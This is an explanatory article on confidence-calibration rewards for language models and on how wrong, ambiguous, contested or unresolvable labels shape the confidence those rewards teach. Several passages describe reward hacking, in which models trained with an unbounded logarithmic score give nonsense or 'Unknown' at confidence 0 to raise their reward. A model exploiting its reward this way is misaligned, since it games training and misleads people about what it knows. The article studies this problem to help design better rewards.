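# Wrong, Contested and Unresolvable Labels in Training Language Models to State Confidence

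## How confidence rewards work and what can be wrong with their labels

A language model generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its answers to factual questions are often right and sometimes wrong, but the tone is usually the same in both cases. One remedy is to have the model state the probability that each answer is right, such as 80%. Several research groups now train models to do this with a confidence reward. A training program asks the model a question, compares its answer with a label (the answer or verdict on record), and returns a score, the reward, based on the stated probability and whether the answer agrees with the label.

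Training with confidence rewards treats the label as the truth. Labels come from people, older datasets and automatic checkers, and some are wrong. Others fit only one reading of the question, or take one side of a question on which informed people disagree. Some questions have no answer that anyone could record. A model trained on such labels still learns to state a confidence number, but it is not obvious what that number means or whether the model can still tell a false claim from a disputed one. Both depend on how the reward works.

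### Why a reward for correct answers encourages guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a trivia question, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is usually 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.

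That reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a known answer, and scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. If the student's best guess has a one in ten chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 marks on average and a blank earns none. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. When the researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers like that exam and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes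 hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), makes the same argument.

If the reward is 1 when the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, it ignores the model's stated confidence, so the model can write "99%" after every answer without lowering its reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion for models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of options. It says that such a reward trains only for accuracy and will probably produce an overconfident model.

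### RLCR: a reward for the answer and the number

The best-known repair is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Write m for the match (1 if the answer agrees with the label, 0 if it does not) and q for the stated confidence. The reward is

m − (q − m)²

The squared part is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting where lower is better. At confidence 0.8, a right answer earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a wrong answer earns 0 − 0.8² = −0.64.

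| Stated confidence | Reward if the answer matches the label | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true probability of the outcome scored. In RLCR, if an answer has probability p of matching the label and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term lowers the reward whenever q differs from p, so the model does best to state p. An answer with an 80% chance of matching earns 0.64 on average at a stated 0.8, but only 0.60 at a stated 1. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to match the label.

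Damani and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being correct. Among answers with confidence stated this way, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

RLCR's reward can also be seen as a weighted sum of exam marks. Kalai and colleagues propose exams that announce a threshold t, give 1 mark for a right answer and deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so that answering raises the expected mark only for a candidate more than t confident. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that adding up the marks from such exams over a range of thresholds yields rewards of the RLCR type. Giving the exam with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces RLCR's own reward. Stating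 a confidence of 0.8 is then equivalent to answering every exam with a threshold below 0.8 and leaving the rest blank.

### Why the scoring rule has to be bounded

If the reward scores only the stated confidence, a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. A bonus for correct answers removes this incentive if it is large enough. Damani and colleagues show that, at every stated confidence q, the bonus must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score that difference is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough.

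The logarithmic score, also a proper scoring rule, fails the test. Its penalty for a right answer is −ln q, which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite bonus can always offset it. With a bonus of 1, an answer that has an even chance of being right and an honest confidence of 0.5 scores about −0.19 on average (0.5 − 0.69), whereas deliberate nonsense at confidence 0 scores 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that nonsense scores better than any honestly rated answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A bounded rule can also fail if it is weighted too heavily. If the Brier term is doubled, nonsense scores better than every honestly rated answer with less than a 50% chance.

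It is less clear how often models find the exploit in practice. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which a model sees a few draws from five options with unknown probabilities and must predict the next draw. A model trained with the logarithmic version of the reward gave an invalid answer at confidence 0 nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier version, accuracy reached 34.4%. But on ordinary questions, their logarithmic model was 59.5% accurate and showed no sign of the exploit.

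Tan and colleagues did find it on ordinary questions, with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. On the hard part of one question set, accuracy was 21% with a plain correctness reward, 20% with RLCR's reward, 10% with the doubled Brier term and 2% with the logarithmic term. On a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy with either of the last two terms fell to almost zero, but the doubled Brier term did no visible harm on an easier maths set. When they dropped the correctness term, accuracy fell to nearly zero everywhere.

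Another way to remove this incentive is to treat the model's answer as fixed and reward only the confidence it states afterward. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does this, which allows it to use a logarithmic score, clipped near 0 and 1 to keep it finite. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no reinforcement learning and applies a version of the Brier score directly to the probabilities the model gives each possible confidence figure. These methods train the model differently, but all of them score its confidence against a label.

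### What the training achieves

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with how often its answers match their labels. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should match, just as it should rain on about three in ten of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this, with zero meaning perfect calibration. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that match their labels, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

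In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, one with RLCR and the other with the plain correctness reward. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs. On HotpotQA questions outside the training set, the RLCR copy had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the plain copy. Their accuracy was similar, at 62.1% for the RLCR copy and 63.0% for the plain copy. The plain copy gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1, although more than a third of them were wrong.

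Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the plain copy to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a number only reduced its error to 0.34, while the RLCR copy had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. Training on maths problems reduced the error less, from 0.26 to 0.10, again with about equal accuracy. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

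The result also holds less well on other kinds of questions. On six datasets unlike the training questions, the RLCR copy's calibration error averaged 0.21, which is far better than the plain copy's 0.46 but still too high for a stated 80% to be reliable. A model can also have a low calibration error by accident. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set where every method got about 90% right, the plain copy looked well calibrated because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, even though those confidences didn't show which answers were wrong. A second measure, the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, detects this problem. Random guessing would score 0.5. On HotpotQA the plain copy scored 0.50 and the RLCR copy 0.69, a real but modest improvement.

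*RL-ARC* (October 2026) still combines correctness with the Brier score, and also has the model state confidence in its reasoning.

### Two task formats

In the experiments above, the model answers a question and rates its own answer. In the other format, the model receives a claim and states the probability that it is true. The label is "true" or "false", and the reward can be the Brier term alone, because the model doesn't choose an answer and so can't choose a bad one on purpose. Ordinary classifiers work this way. Li and colleagues, for example, describe an output of 0.8 as 80% confidence that the label is 1.

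The same number means different things in the two formats. When a model rates a given claim at 0.1, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the claim being false. When it rates its own answer at 0.1, it assigns only that probability to the best answer it could find. The formats are interchangeable for yes-or-no questions, because answering "false" with 0.9 confidence is equivalent to rating the claim at 0.1. They are not interchangeable for open questions, because a rating of 0.1 leaves the remaining 0.9 spread over answers the model never mentions.

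Developers can combine the formats by having the model answer first and then judge whether its own answer is true. Problems with labels affect both formats, but they are easier to see when the model is given a claim to judge, because nothing else varies.

### Four kinds of label trouble

Researchers who build confidence rewards mostly try to keep bad labels out. Damani and colleagues found that the automatic checker made enough errors on maths datasets to make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers, and they list marking errors as a limitation. Both choices are reasonable for testing a reward, but they mean that the good results above come from questions whose labels were, as far as possible, correct.

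A wrong label is one that careful checking would overturn, such as an answer key entry that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Even when the key is correct, the method of comparing answers with it can produce wrong grades. Damani and colleagues required an exact text match on HotpotQA, so a correct answer would be marked wrong if it was worded differently. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as correct on one dataset when its word overlap with the key passed a threshold, so "not Paris" would be accepted when the key was "Paris".

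An ambiguous question has several readings, each of which may have a settled answer. For example, a tomato is a fruit in botany but not in cooking, so both "yes" and "no" can be correct answers to "Is a tomato a fruit?" If a dataset records only "yes", "no" counts as wrong even when it is meant in the cooking sense.

A contested question has one clear reading, but informed people still disagree about the answer and have reasons for their views. An example is whether it is wrong to kill animals for food when other food is available. A claim that answers a contested question is a disputed claim. Clarifying the wording will not resolve the disagreement, and it would be inaccurate to call the minority's labels errors.

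A question is unresolvable if no available procedure yields a correct answer, now or ever. For example, Cleopatra presumably ate something on the morning of her tenth birthday, but nobody will find out what. A question about tomorrow's weather is resolvable, since anyone can answer it by waiting a day.

Real items can fall into more than one of these categories. An annotator may misread a contested question and click the wrong button. The record then contains both honest disagreement and a mistake, and the labels don't show which is which.

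### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A second distinction is between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more knowledge would reduce it. Kalai and colleagues use the birthdays of obscure people as their standard example, because they follow no pattern and a model that never saw the date can only guess. Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to chance or spread in the outcome itself, such as the roll of a fair die, and more knowledge would not reduce it.

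Usage of the term "aleatoric uncertainty" varies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes it as inherent ambiguity, and argues that models have no mechanism for estimating it separately from their own ignorance. Ambiguity is better treated separately from chance, because a clarifying question can remove ambiguity but can't affect how a die lands. Disagreement on a contested question doesn't fit well under either ignorance or chance, because more knowledge may not end it and "chance" poorly describes people's reasons.

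Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote that RLCR's theorem does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Once the model has given its answer, the result of marking it is already fixed, and any remaining doubt comes from the predictor's limited information or computing power. The p in the theorem is a single probability that the answer agrees with the label, whatever the source of the doubt.

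### Four example claims

Four claims show what a single probability can leave out. In each case, someone asks the model for the probability that the claim is true.

- Claim A is plainly false, but one label in ten says "true" because of a slip.
- Claim B has the endorsement of one qualified annotator in ten, on considered grounds. The other nine reject it.
- Claim C concerns an obscure but settled matter. It belongs to a kind of claim of which one in ten is true, and the model cannot tell which. It might, for instance, name one of ten towns as the birthplace of a forgotten botanist.
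- Claim D is that a fair ten-sided die shows a seven.

All four claims get the same confidence, 0.1, because of how the reward is calculated, but a person acting on that number would want to treat them quite differently. They would want to correct the record on claim A, hear the dissenter's case on claim B, and look up claim C. For claim D, there is nothing more to know beyond the 0.1.

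## What number the reward teaches when labels are wrong or divided

The model gives the four claims the same confidence because training compares its number with a label, not with the truth, and the label is "true" equally often for all four kinds of claim.

### The best confidence is the chance that the label says "true"

Take the format in which the model receives a claim and states a probability q that it is true. The label counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and the penalty is the Brier score. Write π for the probability that the label says "true". With probability π the penalty is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q², so the average penalty is

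π(1 − q)² + (1 − π)q²

Multiplying this out gives π − 2πq + q², which equals

(q − π)² + π(1 − π)

The model can't change the second term, because q does not appear in it. The first term is zero when q equals π and positive everywhere else, so the best confidence is π. Whether the claim is true affects this result only through its influence on the label.

The published proofs have the same scope, although most use the word "correctness". In their appendix, Damani and colleagues prove the RLCR theorem for "an arbitrary binary correctness signal", which covers anything a marking program might return. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places the optimum at the expected value of a verdict on whether the answer is valid. Li and colleagues prove that, under their version of the Brier score, a model scores best by putting all its probability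 on the available confidence figure closest to its chance of being right. In training, a label determines what counts as valid or right, so each optimum is the chance of agreeing with the label.

### What slips do to the number

Suppose that every claim is either true or false, and let c be the probability that it is true, given what the model knows. Annotators can slip in two ways. They label a true claim "false" at rate e1 and a false claim "true" at rate e0. A "true" label then comes about either because the claim is true and the annotator gets it right, which has probability c(1 − e1), or because the claim is false and the annotator slips, which has probability (1 − c)e0. Adding the two gives the confidence that the reward teaches:

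π = c(1 − e1) + (1 − c)e0

As c goes from 0 to 1, π changes linearly from e0 to 1 − e1. A model trained on such labels does best by keeping its stated confidence within that range, however sure it is.

| Probability c that the claim is true | Best confidence with no slips | With 5% slips in both directions | With 20% of true claims labelled "false" and no other slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
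| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The same formula works when the model rates its own answer, with c as the probability that the answer is right. Marking by exact text match mostly raises e1. If it rejected one right answer in five, the best confidence to state when c is 1 would be 0.8. A lenient marker raises e0, which teaches the model to state some confidence even when c is 0.

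Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, derive the same line for forecasting questions, assuming that errors are equally common in both directions. They cite an error rate of 1–5% for a system that used web search to settle automatically generated questions. They also note that Polymarket, a betting platform whose questions often appear in forecasting datasets, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially.

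At rates like these, the Brier score only slightly rewards the model for adjusting its stated confidence to account for slips. If a claim is certainly false and 5% of its labels are slips, stating 0 instead of 0.05 raises the average penalty from 0.0475 to 0.05. If the model can state only multiples of 10%, a slip rate of 4% doesn't change the best answer, because 0 is the closest multiple to 4%.

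Slips that are equally common on every topic also leave the ranking of claims by probability intact, provided e1 and e0 add up to less than 1. Slip rates that differ between topics can reverse the order. If annotators accept 30% of false medical claims but make no mistakes in geography, the reward teaches a confidence of 0.3 for a medical claim that is certainly false and 0.2 for a geographical claim with a 20% chance of being true. A calibration test won't reveal the problem if its labels contain the same slips, since 30% of those false medical claims are labelled "true". Developers who know the slip rates can undo the distortion by solving the formula for c.

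### Why all four claims come out at 0.1

Suppose that each of the four example claims has a sampled label, meaning that the dataset records the verdict of one annotator chosen at random.

- Claim A is plainly false, so c is 0, and annotators slip on one label in ten, so e0 is 0.1. The formula gives 0 × (1 − e1) + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.
- One qualified annotator in ten endorses claim B. People disagree about whether it is true, so there is no agreed c to put into the formula, but a randomly drawn annotator says "true" with probability 0.1.
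- Claim C belongs to a kind of claim of which one in ten is true, and its labels are accurate. Here c is 0.1 and both slip rates are 0, so π is 0.1.
- Claim D is true when the ten-sided die shows a seven. The label records the roll, so π is 0.1.

A developer who looks only at the training scores can't tell the two kinds of claim apart either. At a stated confidence of 0.1, the penalty on each claim is 0.81 when the label is "true" and 0.01 when it is "false". With one label in ten "true", the average penalty is 0.09 for both kinds.

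Real labels can reflect both disagreement and error. If the annotators who judge claim B each click the wrong button 5% of the time, "true" appears with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. The reward then teaches the model to state 14% confidence, as it would for a correctly labelled claim with a 14% chance of being true.

### A majority label turns a dispute into a falsehood

Developers can instead ask several annotators about each claim and record the majority verdict. This helps with claim A because slips rarely outnumber correct verdicts. The majority label is therefore "false", and the best confidence falls to 0, as it should.

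The best confidence for claim B also falls to 0. Nine in ten qualified annotators reject the claim, so with a large panel the majority label is always "false". The model then scores best by giving claim B the same confidence as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A different scoring rule can't recover the minority's considered opinion, because the data no longer contains it.

| Claim | Best confidence with sampled labels | Best confidence with majority labels from a large panel |
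|---|---|---|
| A: plainly false, with slips | 0.1 | 0 |
| B: one in ten endorses it | 0.1 | 0 |
| C: obscure but settled | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D: a die roll | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model therefore learns to give a disputed claim the same number as a die roll if labels are sampled, and the same number as a falsehood if they are set by majority vote. The numbers for claims C and D are the same either way, because annotators who look up the birthplace or watch the die all agree.

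With a small panel, the best confidence also depends on the panel's size. A majority of three randomly drawn annotators will endorse claim B about 3% of the time, so its best confidence is 0.03. For a claim that 60% of annotators endorse, the best confidence is about 0.65 with a panel of three and 0.75 with a panel of eleven, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows. A model trained on majority labels from small panels learns numbers that are neither the chance that a claim is true nor the share of people who believe it.

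### Why "this is disputed" is a losing answer

When the model chooses its own answer, the reward also affects which answer it gives to a contested question. Suppose 60% of annotators answer "yes" to such a question, 40% answer "no", and the label is one annotator's answer drawn at random. Under RLCR, an answer whose stated confidence equals its chance of matching the label earns, on average, the square of that chance. "Yes" at confidence 0.6 therefore earns an average of 0.36, and "no" at confidence 0.4 earns 0.16.

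Suppose the model answers "informed people disagree about this", which is accurate. No annotator gave that label, so the answer never matches. The reward is −q², where q is the stated confidence, so the model can get at most 0, and only by stating a confidence of 0. If it states 0.95 because it is nearly sure that people disagree, its reward is about −0.90.

Even when annotators are more evenly split, saying that the question is disputed earns less than naming a side. If they divide equally among ten answers, naming any one of them at confidence 0.1 still earns 0.01 on average. Majority labels strengthen the incentive to name a side, because "yes" at confidence 1 then matches every time and earns the full reward of 1. Training therefore pushes the model to name the most popular side without mentioning the dispute. The only way to reverse this is to change what counts as a match, for example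 by adding "disputed" as a possible label.

### Other rewards move the incentive but not the target

Tan and colleagues study confidence rewards in a general form. The model receives f(q) for an answer marked right and g(q) for one marked wrong, so its average reward is

π f(q) + (1 − π) g(q)

Two claims with the same π have the same average reward at every q, whatever f and g are. So if claims A to D are labeled "true" equally often, no scoring rule can give the model a higher average reward for treating them differently.

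In the answer format, the choice of rule can still affect how the model handles a dispute. The table applies several rewards to the question with the 60/40 split. The Brier-log hybrid, one of the schemes Tan and colleagues tested, gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

| Reward | Average for "yes" at confidence 0.6 | Best possible for an answer that never matches |
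|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.23 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic penalty | −0.07 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic reward, "this is disputed" at confidence 0 scores better than "yes". But at that confidence, any other answer that is certain not to match the label earns the same reward of 0, so the reward doesn't favor the accurate description over nonsense. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, one model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0 toward the end of training with rewards that allow this exploit.

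Another approach gives partial credit for abstaining. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for an explicit "I don't know". If the marking program accepted "this is disputed" as an abstention, the model would still do better to answer "yes" in a 60/40 dispute, which earns 0.6 on average. It would do better to abstain when a dispute had three or more sides and no answer reached 50%, but also when its best guess on an obscure factual question had a 45% chance of being right. An abstention would therefore not show whether the annotators disagreed or the model lacked knowledge.

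Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with almost no confidence when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. A developer has to make the same choice for disputed questions. If nobody makes it, the marking rule still determines which response is rewarded.

When the model only judges claims, switching to the logarithmic score leaves the best confidence at π but penalizes errors in confidence near 0 and 1 much more heavily. If annotators label a plainly false claim "true" 1% of the time, stating 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises the model's average Brier penalty by less than 1% but its average logarithmic penalty by about 25%. At a stated confidence of 0, a single "true" label makes the logarithmic penalty infinite. Wrong labels therefore push a very confident model toward the middle much more strongly under the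 logarithmic score.

Paleka and colleagues calculate how much this matters when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of the labels has flipped. A forecaster who always states the true probability has an average penalty of 0.5 + η. The penalty is lower if the forecaster raises every forecast below 2η/(1 + 2η) to that figure and limits high forecasts in the same way. With 5% of labels flipped, the limits are about 0.09 and 0.91, and the average penalty falls from 0.550 to 0.545. Stating the exact chance that the label is "yes" lowers it slightly further, to 0.543.

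They conclude from this that noisy labels stop scoring rules from being strictly proper. More precisely, the rule remains proper for the label. A forecaster who states the true probability scores worse because the score depends on a different event, which label is assigned.

Some of the rewards that Tan and colleagues designed penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. The confidence that maximizes expected reward is still π, so the asymmetry matters only when training doesn't bring the model to π. In their experiments, models trained with rewards that were lenient toward overconfidence tended to be more overconfident than the others. An asymmetric reward could therefore offset an error in one direction, but it would push confidence the same way on disputed and obscure claims.

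### Why a full set of probabilities does not help either

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's probabilities for every possible answer do not show where its uncertainty comes from, so reporting all of them instead of one number would not reveal the source.

They compare two distributions over the possible answers. One, p*, is the true distribution, and the other, p, is the model's prediction. For a question with one right answer, such as which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, p* puts all its probability on insulin. For the request to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, they estimate from Wikipedia that p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. They then use a standard identity:

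cross-entropy of p* and p = entropy of p* + divergence of p from p*

The cross-entropy is the average logarithmic penalty when answers come from p* and the model predicts p. The entropy measures how spread out the true answers are, and is zero when only one answer is possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the prediction is from the true distribution, and is zero only when the two are the same. Tomov and colleagues identify the entropy with aleatoric uncertainty and the divergence with epistemic uncertainty. The Brier penalty splits in the same way, into the spread π(1 − π) and the squared gap (q − π)².

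Claims C and D show that the same average penalty can come entirely from chance, as with the die roll, or entirely from ignorance, as with the obscure claims. The model gives both a probability of 0.1. For the die roll, the true distribution is 0.1 and 0.9, so the entropy is 0.325 and the divergence is zero. Each obscure claim is already settled, so its entropy is zero, and its divergence is 0.105 if the claim is false and 2.303 if it is true. Since one such claim in ten is true, the divergence averages 0.325, the same as the die roll's entropy.

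Their Proposition 3.3 generalizes the point. Suppose a question has K possible answers and the model predicts a distribution p. If the true distribution is exactly p, the divergence is zero. If the only correct answer is instead the one with the lowest probability under p, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least ln K. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no quantity calculated from it alone can show whether the model has correctly predicted a spread of answers or is badly wrong about a single one. A stated confidence that gives the probability of one answer contains less information than the full distribution, so it has the same limitation.

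The theorem behind RLCR "does not distinguish between" the two uncertainties either, as Damani and colleagues concede in their footnote.

To apply this to a contested question, a developer has to choose what p* represents, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The questions that Tomov and colleagues use have several answers that everyone would accept as correct, whereas people disagree about which answer to a contested question is correct. If the developer takes the annotator shares as p*, a model that states 0.1 for claim B has no epistemic uncertainty, and claim B is like the die roll. If the developer instead assumes that one side is right, p* puts all its probability on that side, and claim B is like the obscure birthplace. The reward is the same under both interpretations because it depends only on the labels.

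The proposition covers only what can be calculated from the predicted distribution. It does not rule out a second reported number, a written explanation or a measurement of the model's internal activity, although Tomov and colleagues' experiments with internal measurements were not encouraging.

### When the model can recognise individual claims

The calculations above treat each label as a fresh draw, but a claim in a dataset often has just one label that never changes. If claim A is false but mislabelled "true", a model that recognises it does best to state a confidence of 1. For nine similar claims correctly labelled "false", it does best to state 0. The figure of 0.1 then holds only for new claims, whose labels the model has not memorised.

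In RLCR, the averaging happens across questions. Damani and colleagues had the model attempt each question 32 times, and the program marked all 32 attempts against the same label. A wrong label therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction on every attempt at that question, and the correction has to come from other, separately labelled questions that the model treats as similar. The researchers went through the training data only once, which probably left little opportunity to memorise individual labels. A developer who repeats a small dataset many times should expect more memorisation.

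Language models readily memorise wrong labels, but without necessarily losing what they have learned about the right answers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models trained on four-digit addition and on puzzles that required combining two relationships, with some wrong labels in each dataset. When a model gave a memorised wrong answer, it still computed the intermediate results of the correct calculation, and interfering with that calculation also made the model worse at recalling the memorised answer.

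*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found something similar in arithmetic with about 80% noisy labels. The models could recover the correct rule internally, but fitting the noisy labels suppressed it in their output. Very early in training, they often memorised noisy labels faster than clean ones. Both studies support the argument for claim A much better than the argument for claim B, because they used problems with an exact rule, and contested questions have none.

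Even without memorisation, the same dataset can teach different models to state different confidences, because the reward averages labels only over claims that a model can't tell apart. If labelling slips occur mostly on claims with a double negative, a capable model can learn to state a higher confidence for false claims worded that way and close to 0 for other false claims. If half of a group of claims are plainly false and 20% of annotators endorse each of the others, a model that can't distinguish the two halves does best to state 0.1 for every claim, while a model that can does best to state 0 for the plainly false claims and 0.2 for the others.

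This also means that the best confidence for claim C can eventually differ from that for the other claims. A model that learns where the botanist was born does best by moving its confidence to 0 or 1. Learning more about the world does not change the best confidence for claim A, B or D, as long as the labels keep arriving in the same proportions. How the confidence changes with new information is therefore more informative than the confidence alone, but it still does not distinguish a slip, a dispute and a die roll, which all stay at 0.1.

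### What the reward leaves alone

A model can state 0.1 for both claims B and C while representing them differently internally. The reward doesn't encourage the model to express this difference, but it doesn't penalise the internal difference either. Two models that state the same confidence figures earn the same reward, even if only one represents the source of its uncertainty.

The same is true of anything the model writes before the number. In one of their prompts, Damani and colleagues ask the model to analyse its uncertainty, including ambiguities in the question and other approaches that might lead to different answers. The training program checks that the analysis is present and correctly formatted, but does not score its content. The model could write that a minority of experts would accept claim B, and that it can't tell which of ten towns is correct for claim C. If it then states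 0.1 for both claims, it gets the same reward as it would with the two explanations swapped.

Training can still favour a good analysis indirectly, if writing one helps the model reach a better number. Damani and colleagues found some evidence that the written reasoning contains useful information. They trained separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, using either the RLCR model's text with the confidence figure removed or the output of the model trained only for correctness. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR text, but at 7 billion parameters there was little difference. The test did not measure whether the text identified the source of the doubt.

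On maths problems, the analyses were often generic and did not refer to particular steps in the solution. Damani and colleagues also left out a penalty that developers often add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. If the original model described disputes differently from gaps in its own knowledge, nothing in the training objective directly preserved that distinction.

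## Telling wrong labels from real disagreement, and repairing the wrong ones

Training can't distinguish an annotator's mistake from considered disagreement, so the people who build the dataset have to do that first, and they need more information about each item than a single label.

### What counting dissenters can show

More verdicts are the cheapest extra information to collect. Suppose ten annotators judge a plainly false claim, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking "true" by mistake. All ten get it right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so mistakes alone produce at least one dissenter about 65% of the time, but three or more only about 7% of the time.

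| Chance that any one annotator says "true" | At least one "true" among ten | At least three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |

A developer who on that basis treats one or two dissenters as slips and three or more as a real split still can't use the count to tell claims A and B apart. Any one annotator has a 10% chance of calling either claim true, so the 10% row describes both, and a larger panel only estimates the same 10% more precisely.

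If contested claims are rare, the rule also works less well on larger minorities than the table suggests. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims are plainly false, with a 10% slip rate, and the other 50 are contested, with 30% of annotators endorsing them. About 67 of the false claims and 31 of the contested ones will have three or more dissenters. About two-thirds of the flagged claims therefore result from slips, and the rule misses about 19 of the 50 disputes. Slips may not be independent. A double negative that confuses one annotator will probably confuse others, so four or five people can make the same mistake.

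Asking the same person again some weeks later is more informative than asking a new one. Someone who slipped at random on claim A will repeat the slip only one time in ten, but someone who thought about claim B and endorsed it will probably endorse it again. A repeated answer isn't necessarily reasonable, though. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator without medical expertise who twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. Someone has to look at the annotator's reasons to distinguish this case from qualified dissent.

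### A procedure for sorting splits

1. Have several people label each item separately, and let them answer "I don't know".
2. Ask for a one-sentence reason with each label, at the time of labelling. Reasons that people supply afterwards may not be the ones they acted on.
3. After a few weeks, show the annotators all the reasons given for an item, without names and including their own. Ask whether each reason supports its label.
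4. Send the splits that remain to people with expertise in the subject, who can look things up and read both sides' reasons.
5. Record the cause of each split beside the labels, and keep the original labels.

The wording of the question in the third step matters, because a judge who rejects claim B may still see that the dissenter's reason is competent. If the question on the form is "Do you agree?", nine judges in ten will vote against the dissenter, and the procedure becomes a slower way of taking a majority vote.

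The recorded cause determines what the developer should do with the item.

| Cause | How it shows up | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The annotator withdraws the label on rereading | Remove or correct the label |
| Wrong answer key | Annotators agree with one another but not with the key | Correct the key |
| Ambiguity | The reasons fit different readings of the question | Rewrite the question, or label each reading |
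| Missing knowledge | An expert or a source settles the matter | Record the settled answer |
| Dispute | Experts understand each other's reasons and still differ | Keep the split |
| No means of settling it | Nobody can name evidence that would decide it | Mark the item unresolvable |

Keeping a split still leaves open how to turn it into a training label, which is a separate decision.

### An experiment that separated errors by their reasons

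In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) carried out the first three steps on 500 natural language inference items. In this task, a person reads a premise and decides whether it makes a second sentence true, false or neither. The items came from ChaosNLI, an earlier dataset with labels from 100 crowd-workers per item, and the original annotators had disagreed on every one.

Four trained annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, gave every item one or more labels and wrote a sentence to justify each label, which produced 1,933 pairs of a label and a reason. At least a month later, the same four people judged all the pairs without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label on an item as an error if none of the people who had given it stood by their own reason.

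In one example, the premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second sentence was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "true", giving the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but in the second round all four annotators rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it. Two answered "neither" because the premise gives no upper limit, and everyone accepted that reason. The fourth answered "false" because the premise mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator later withdrew the reason, although two of the others found it acceptable.

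Before the second round, the items had 878 distinct labels in total, an average of 1.76 per item. On reconsidering their own labels, the annotators removed 129 of these, about one in seven. Much of the disagreement remained, with an average of 1.50 labels per item. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

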